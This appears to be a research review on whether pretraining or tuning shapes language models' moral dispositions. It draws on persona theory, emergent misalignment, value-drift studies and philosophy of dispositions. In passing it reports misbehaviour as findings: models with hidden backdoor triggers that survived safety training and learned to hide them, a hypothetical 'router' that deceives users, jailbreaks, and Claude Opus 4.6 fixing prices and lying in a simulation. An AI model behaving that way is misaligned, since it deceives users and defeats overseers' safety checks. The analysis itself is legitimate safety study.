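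Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training changed the base model more than spreading ten times as many throughout. After tuning, the two models made similar shares of misaligned choices, 15.2% with the late examples and 13.2% with the spread-out ones. The tendency therefore doesn't have to build up slowly over trillions of words, since a short stage of training on such examples just before tuning works nearly as well. It is hard to say whether that stage belongs to pretraining or is an early form of tuning.

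Pretraining on examples of good AI systems gave models no protection against emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful tuning makes a model broadly misaligned. However, the models' better conduct persisted through further training on harmless data. The lack of protection fits the persona account fairly well, since a model trained on text about many good AI systems can still represent bad ones.

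To study the spread of misalignment in a more controlled setting, Askin and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model on artificial tasks that each had two acceptable kinds of answer, and arbitrarily labelled one kind "misaligned". They then aligned the model and retrained it on the "misaligned" answers for one task in one subject. On the hardest task, raising the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread to other subjects from 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made almost no difference. Pretraining can therefore influence how far the effects of later tuning spread, even when the behaviour has no moral content.

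### Which tuning stage sets a model's stated values

*Value Drifts* holds pretraining fixed and varies the tuning. It tests Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during tuning with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised tuning largely set the stances, and most of the change came early. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

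Trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the same base model hardly became more neutral but supported immigration 15 points more often. The datasets differ in the same way, with about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up political stances from data that nobody chose for that purpose.

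Preference tuning substantially changed these stances only when the paired answers expressed sharply different values. With such pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when they opposed it. The model had rarely opposed immigration before. Reinforcement learning with a reward model barely changed the stances in either case, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for drifting from the earlier model.

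*Value Drifts* and the experiment by Tice and colleagues varied different things, so comparing them doesn't show which stage matters more. In *Value Drifts*, tuning set the models' stances on topics that the tuning data covered, while in the other experiment the effect of pretraining persisted on questions that the tuning data mostly left out. Both results would make sense if tuning decides a model's conduct where it provides examples and pretraining decides much of the rest. One could test this by giving the four models from the pretraining experiment a second round of tuning that covers deception and power-seeking, and seeing whether the differences between them disappear.

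A stance on immigration also differs from a moral disposition, since honest and dishonest people hold every position on it. A base model can already write answers that support immigration, oppose it or avoid taking a side. Changing how often it gives each kind of answer reweights its outputs, and *Value Drifts* did not examine the models' internals.

Newer results from Google DeepMind cover conduct as well as opinions. Its interpretability team applied only supervised tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had been through every training stage. The two groups scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team attributes most of Gemini's safety properties to the combination of pretraining and supervised tuning, but warns that this may not hold for other model families.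 The comparison can show that the later stages added little, but because both groups had the same pretraining and supervised tuning, it can't separate the effects of those two stages.

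## What the evidence implies about where moral dispositions reside

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help forge a will, however the user words the request. Someone who asks where this honesty resides might want to know where the network stores the concept of forgery, what makes the chatbot refuse when it could comply, or which stage of training explains the tendency. These questions can have different answers.

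Storage is the easiest to study, and the evidence mostly points to pretraining. Base models already represent some moral distinctions, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Probes detected emotion as accurately in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions, although tuning rearranged the geometry of the representations. But a model can have a moral concept without being disposed to act morally, just as a forger understands what forgery is.

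Researchers intervene on a network to find out what causes its behaviour. If two networks share every concept and differ only in how strongly recognised harm leads to refusal, the strength of that link explains why one refuses and the other doesn't. To explain how the link arose, researchers have to vary the training itself, and few experiments do.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the best-known account of how the training stages fit together. To predict what people will write, a network has to model what they believe and want, so in pretraining it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Tuning then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. On this account, a moral disposition is a trait of a character, built mostly from what the model learned in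 pretraining.

In their example of such a simulation, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model had David put his ambition first and write a lukewarm reference. To write this, a network has to represent a conflict between friendship and self-interest, though it needn't favour either.

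The best argument for the persona selection model is that reusing a character is the simplest way to fit the tuning data. Nearly all of that data consists of dialogues whose answers a helpful, decent person could plausibly have given. A pretrained network can already simulate such people pursuing goals in many kinds of situations, so training should tend to adapt that ability before it builds a new source of goals. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses across vertebrates.

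They also point to odd behaviour that no developer would have trained for. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. These quirks almost certainly come from pretraining text, but they are weaker evidence about the source of a stable tendency such as honesty.

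The persona account also explains known results more easily than it predicts new ones. If models trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved in other areas, a defender could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. Defenders can reply that the flaws in the training examples look deliberate, and that for some other results the account could not have explained the opposite outcome as easily. For example, models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century.

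The word "refines" also leaves open how much tuning can change. If tuning can change a character's values as much as developers like, the persona account does little to explain where those values come from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues make the stronger claim that tuning changes only how strongly a persona is expressed, but their evidence comes from a few traits in two families of open models.

### Agency outside the persona

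Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. In the "shoggoth" view at one end, named after a popular picture of a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. In the "operating system" view at the other end, the network only runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it.

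The "router" view falls between these and holds that tuning builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question, but the system still deceives the user.

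In that case the disposition to deceive is in the switching rule, which the model learned in tuning, and a study of either character's honesty would miss it. Researchers could build such a model and check whether a probe trained to detect lying characters also detects the switch.

Reinforcement learning is the other main source of doubt. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through it without any human games to imitate, so it can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on an existing character. Marks and colleagues expect the case for reuse to weaken as developers do more of this training. They cite two studies on whether tuning teaches anything new. One found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. In the other, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks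 and colleagues did not find the persona account any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded tuning, but they call this an intuitive impression, not a measurement.

### Tuning and settled conduct

A second position is that moral dispositions lie in how tuning weights what the model learned in pretraining. A base model can continue a judge's ruling or a swindler's letter, but is itself neither honest nor dishonest. If a disposition is a stable tendency, the model acquires one only when tuning makes one kind of conduct the default.

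An experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this position. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. Heads meant working out the odds of a dice roll, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants that changed the tasks and which side of the coin led to each, the tuned model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about a 50% probability.

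The model was writing the user's words here, so the preference had spread beyond the Assistant, the role that tuning was meant to shape. The base model showed no such preference on the same text. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes.

But the new conduct doesn't extend to everything the tuned model writes. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a programming file and continued it. Marks and colleagues find that tuned models usually continue ordinary text much as base models do. Extremely harmful text is an exception. Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time they gave it the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax.

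The main problem with this position is that base models have a weighting too. Some already refuse many harmful requests. Models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on different text still behaved differently after identical tuning. A tuned model's weights are the base model's weights plus a change, and its behavior depends on the sum.

### The prompt and the rest of the system

A third position is that moral dispositions belong only to the whole system, including the prompt, any reasoning the model writes and any filters around it. The same weights can produce very different behavior in different settings. After researchers removed its refusal direction, for example, the largest Llama 2 model still refused most harmful requests under its default system prompt, but complied with most of them without that prompt.

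Whether a model reasons before it answers can matter just as much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data with varying shares of harmful answers. With 75% harmful answers, the model's conduct worsened by 30 percentage points when it answered directly, but about 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, hid most of this change. With 90% harmful answers, the change showed even after full reasoning. Reasoning improved every model's conduct, which left less room for differences between models, but this effect was too small to explain the result. The paper suggests that reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again. It proposes testing a related explanation, that the fine-tuning mainly changed direct answers, by fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included.

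Some philosophers reach a similar position by asking what a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the abstract model partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any coherent description to fit it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may run on several servers, each of which may handle many other conversations.

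Beckmann and Butlin favour the model as it runs in a single conversation, along with two alternatives based on personas. They answer an objection from Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also dispute Birch's view that the characters are only projections in the user's mind.

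These philosophers mostly want to know whether anything here has a mind. But something can have a disposition without having a mind, as a fragile glass does.

A model's disposition can lie in its weights even if prompts change how it behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a key that no longer opens a front door after the owner changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. One response is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it still has this disposition after the lock is changed. Similarly, a model's weights can hold a disposition to be honest under one prompt and dishonest under another.

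A model's weights can dispose it to tell the truth only when instructed to, but few people would call that honesty, because a person who behaved that way wouldn't be honest. The weights determine how the model's conduct depends on the setting, and words like "honest" often describe only the weights and the setting together.

### Masked or gone

If tuning only bypasses a harmful mechanism, the model might still have a harmful disposition that doesn't show. A standard example in philosophy is a glass wrapped in packing material. Most people would call the glass fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, which conflicts with the simplest account of dispositions, on which an object is fragile if it would break when struck. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility.

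The toxic neurons in GPT-2 look similar to a glass in packing, since tuning left them almost unchanged and shifted the activations that reach them. But packing is separate from the glass, whereas this shift comes from the network's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether part of an object can mask the object's disposition. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same brittle structure as a glass and a built-in property that would remove this structure whenever anyone struck it. He argues that the object isn't fragile. Ashwell, in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones too. Her example is a berry with an indigestible skin, which is poisonous even though it is safe to swallow whole.

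David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This makes the disagreement more tractable. Suppose a tuned model complies with 2% of plainly worded harmful requests and 60% of those that use a jailbreak. If one request in a hundred uses a jailbreak, the model complies with about 2.6% overall. If half of them do, it complies with 31%. With its network unchanged, the model could count as having lost its harmful tendency in a school's homework tool and as having kept it in a public release that anyone can attack, because the choice of relevant cases differs.

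Whether tuning masks a tendency or removes it is partly an empirical question. If the tendency is masked, cancelling what tuning added should bring back the old behavior through the old mechanism. In the test by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, cancelling DPO's average shift did this partly in GPT-2 but hardly at all in Gemma. So "masked" fairly describes part of GPT-2's toxicity. For Gemma, the test doesn't show whether the tendency is gone or a more complicated change is suppressing it.

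A successful jailbreak is weaker evidence of a masked tendency than it seems, because an object can mimic a disposition it lacks. Philosophers give the example of a styrofoam dish, which isn't fragile but would break when struck if someone who hated the sound of the blow tore it apart. Marks and colleagues suspect that optimised jailbreak strings exploit faults in the network, a bit like getting an author drunk so that a character behaves differently. If so, the harmful answer may reveal little about what the model was disposed to do. Researchers could help distinguish a masked tendency from a mimicked one by checking whether the answer depends on the same components as harmful answers did before tuning.

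Behaviour alone often can't show where a model's moral dispositions reside. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that different dispositions can produce the same sample of outputs. It cites a 2024 study in which models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour kept that behaviour through supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide it. The paper recommends disturbing the representations thought to matter and measuring whether the model returns to appropriate conduct. Further training is a less useful test because it changes the model and may create the tendency it seems to uncover.

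### Why neither stage has a fixed share

Even if researchers knew exactly which mechanisms tuning left in place, they might not be able to tell how much of a model's good conduct came from pretraining and how much from tuning. Suppose two base models go through the same tuning, and researchers measure how often each complies with harmful requests.

| | Before tuning | After tuning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
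| Base model A | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Base model B | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Gap between A and B | 30 points | 45 points | |

The worst compliance rate in the table is 90%, for B before tuning, and the best is 5%, for A after tuning. Better pretraining and tuning together account for the 85-point difference. If we change the pretraining first, compliance falls from 90% to 60%, and tuning then lowers it to 5%, so pretraining accounts for 30 points (35%) and tuning for 55 (65%). If we tune first, compliance falls from 90% to 50%, and changing the pretraining then lowers it to 5%, so pretraining accounts for 45 points (53%) and tuning for 40 (47%).

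Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers about which stage matters more. The order of calculation matters because tuning lowers compliance by 15 points more in A than in the other model, and those 15 points depend on both stages together. Averaging the two orders attributes 37.5 points to pretraining and 47.5 to tuning, but splitting the 15 points equally is only a convention.

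Narrower questions still have definite answers. This tuning lowers A's compliance by 55 points, and someone who has to use it would gain 45 points by starting from A instead of B. But these numbers may not apply to other base models or tuning methods.

Real training stages interact in this way too. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Another model wrote the reflections to follow a list of principles, and each came after a marker that later introduced the assistant's answers. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, about 0.55% of them from the reflections. After the same supervised tuning, the model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about AI 18 percentage points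 less often than a model pretrained without them.

This advantage appeared when the tuning answers expressed the same persona as the reflections, but not when the researchers used the original answers from public datasets. Neither stage was enough alone, so attributing a fixed share of the advantage to the reflections would make little sense.

Some use of specific principles did carry over from pretraining. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every tuning example that cited a particular principle. On average, the model pretrained with reflections still cited the missing principles 21% as often as it did after full tuning, while the ordinary model never cited them. Timing also mattered, since a model that received the same reflections only near the end of pretraining behaved no better than the ordinary one in the moral dilemmas.

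The researchers conclude that tuning "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", which goes further than their evidence. They used only supervised tuning, and its safety examples targeted dangerous requests, not moral dilemmas. *Value Drifts* found that supervised tuning largely set models' stances on the topics it covered. The reflections are also unusual pretraining text, because they show the assistant's intended values directly. The results are therefore better evidence of what pretraining can do when developers design it for this purpose than of what ordinary human writing contributes.

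### From refusal to moral conduct

The same experiment is one of the few that compare refusal with something closer to morality. If both depended on the same mechanism, a change that damaged one should damage the other about as much. When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their models, resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in all of them. The models also made worse choices in moral dilemmas, but those trained on reflections throughout pretraining still chose better than the others. Changing the marker before the assistant's answers also broke refusals but barely changed the models' values.

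Jailbreak resistance and moral choices in the dilemmas also responded to different parts of training. Adding reflections only near the end of pretraining improved resistance to jailbreaks but had no effect on choices in the dilemmas. Raising the share of safety examples in the tuning data from zero to 60% made the models more resistant to jailbreaks but barely changed their moral choices. Most of the gain in resistance came by the time the share reached 5%. When the researchers trained the finished models further on chemistry lessons, harmful compliance on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models with early reflections lost as much resistance as the others but still made better choices in the dilemmas.

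This is good evidence against treating refusal as a measure of moral character. Even if tuning adds refusal through a thin, easily broken link, we may still learn little from that about honesty or fairness.

The moral dilemmas are an imperfect measure too. In one, an AI system discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two options, because models this small often hedged or refused when asked to write an answer. A model might favour the right option on such a test and act differently in a long task.

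Emergent misalignment supports a broader conclusion than refusal does, because it suggests that a model's moral conduct in different areas has some common cause, such as persona features. But the misalignment spreads unevenly between tasks, so the common cause can't explain everything. The evidence that fine-tuning reuses pretrained material therefore extends to some broad moral traits, though the details of how refusal works probably don't apply to them.

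### From open models to the strongest systems

Most studies of model internals used open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Results from stronger systems are mostly consistent with theirs. OpenAI found persona features in GPT-4o, and Marks and colleagues report that feature dictionaries learned before tuning usually still work afterwards, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models suggested that the stages after supervised tuning added little to the models' safety. But these results come from the companies that built the models, and outsiders can't repeat the internal analyses without access to the weights. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

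Scale could make pretraining more important. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early reflections over late ones in the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 in the larger model. But they compared only two sizes, and even the larger model trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 3.

The growth of reinforcement learning could make pretraining less important. Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, whereas their own models had no reinforcement learning. They don't know whether the link between the assistant and the pretrained persona would survive it. The strongest systems are also rewarded for succeeding at long tasks, which might encourage conduct that developers didn't intend. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6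 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. The persona account can explain this, because the ruthless manager is a familiar character in pretraining text. But a tendency learned from rewards, without a persona, could produce the same conduct.

Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to be least reliable where a system does work no person does, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. They are less sure about systems that talk and reason in ordinary language. Text about earlier assistants enters the pretraining data of later models, giving each new model a more detailed assistant character to start from. Behavior that one generation learned in fine-tuning can therefore reach the next through pretraining.
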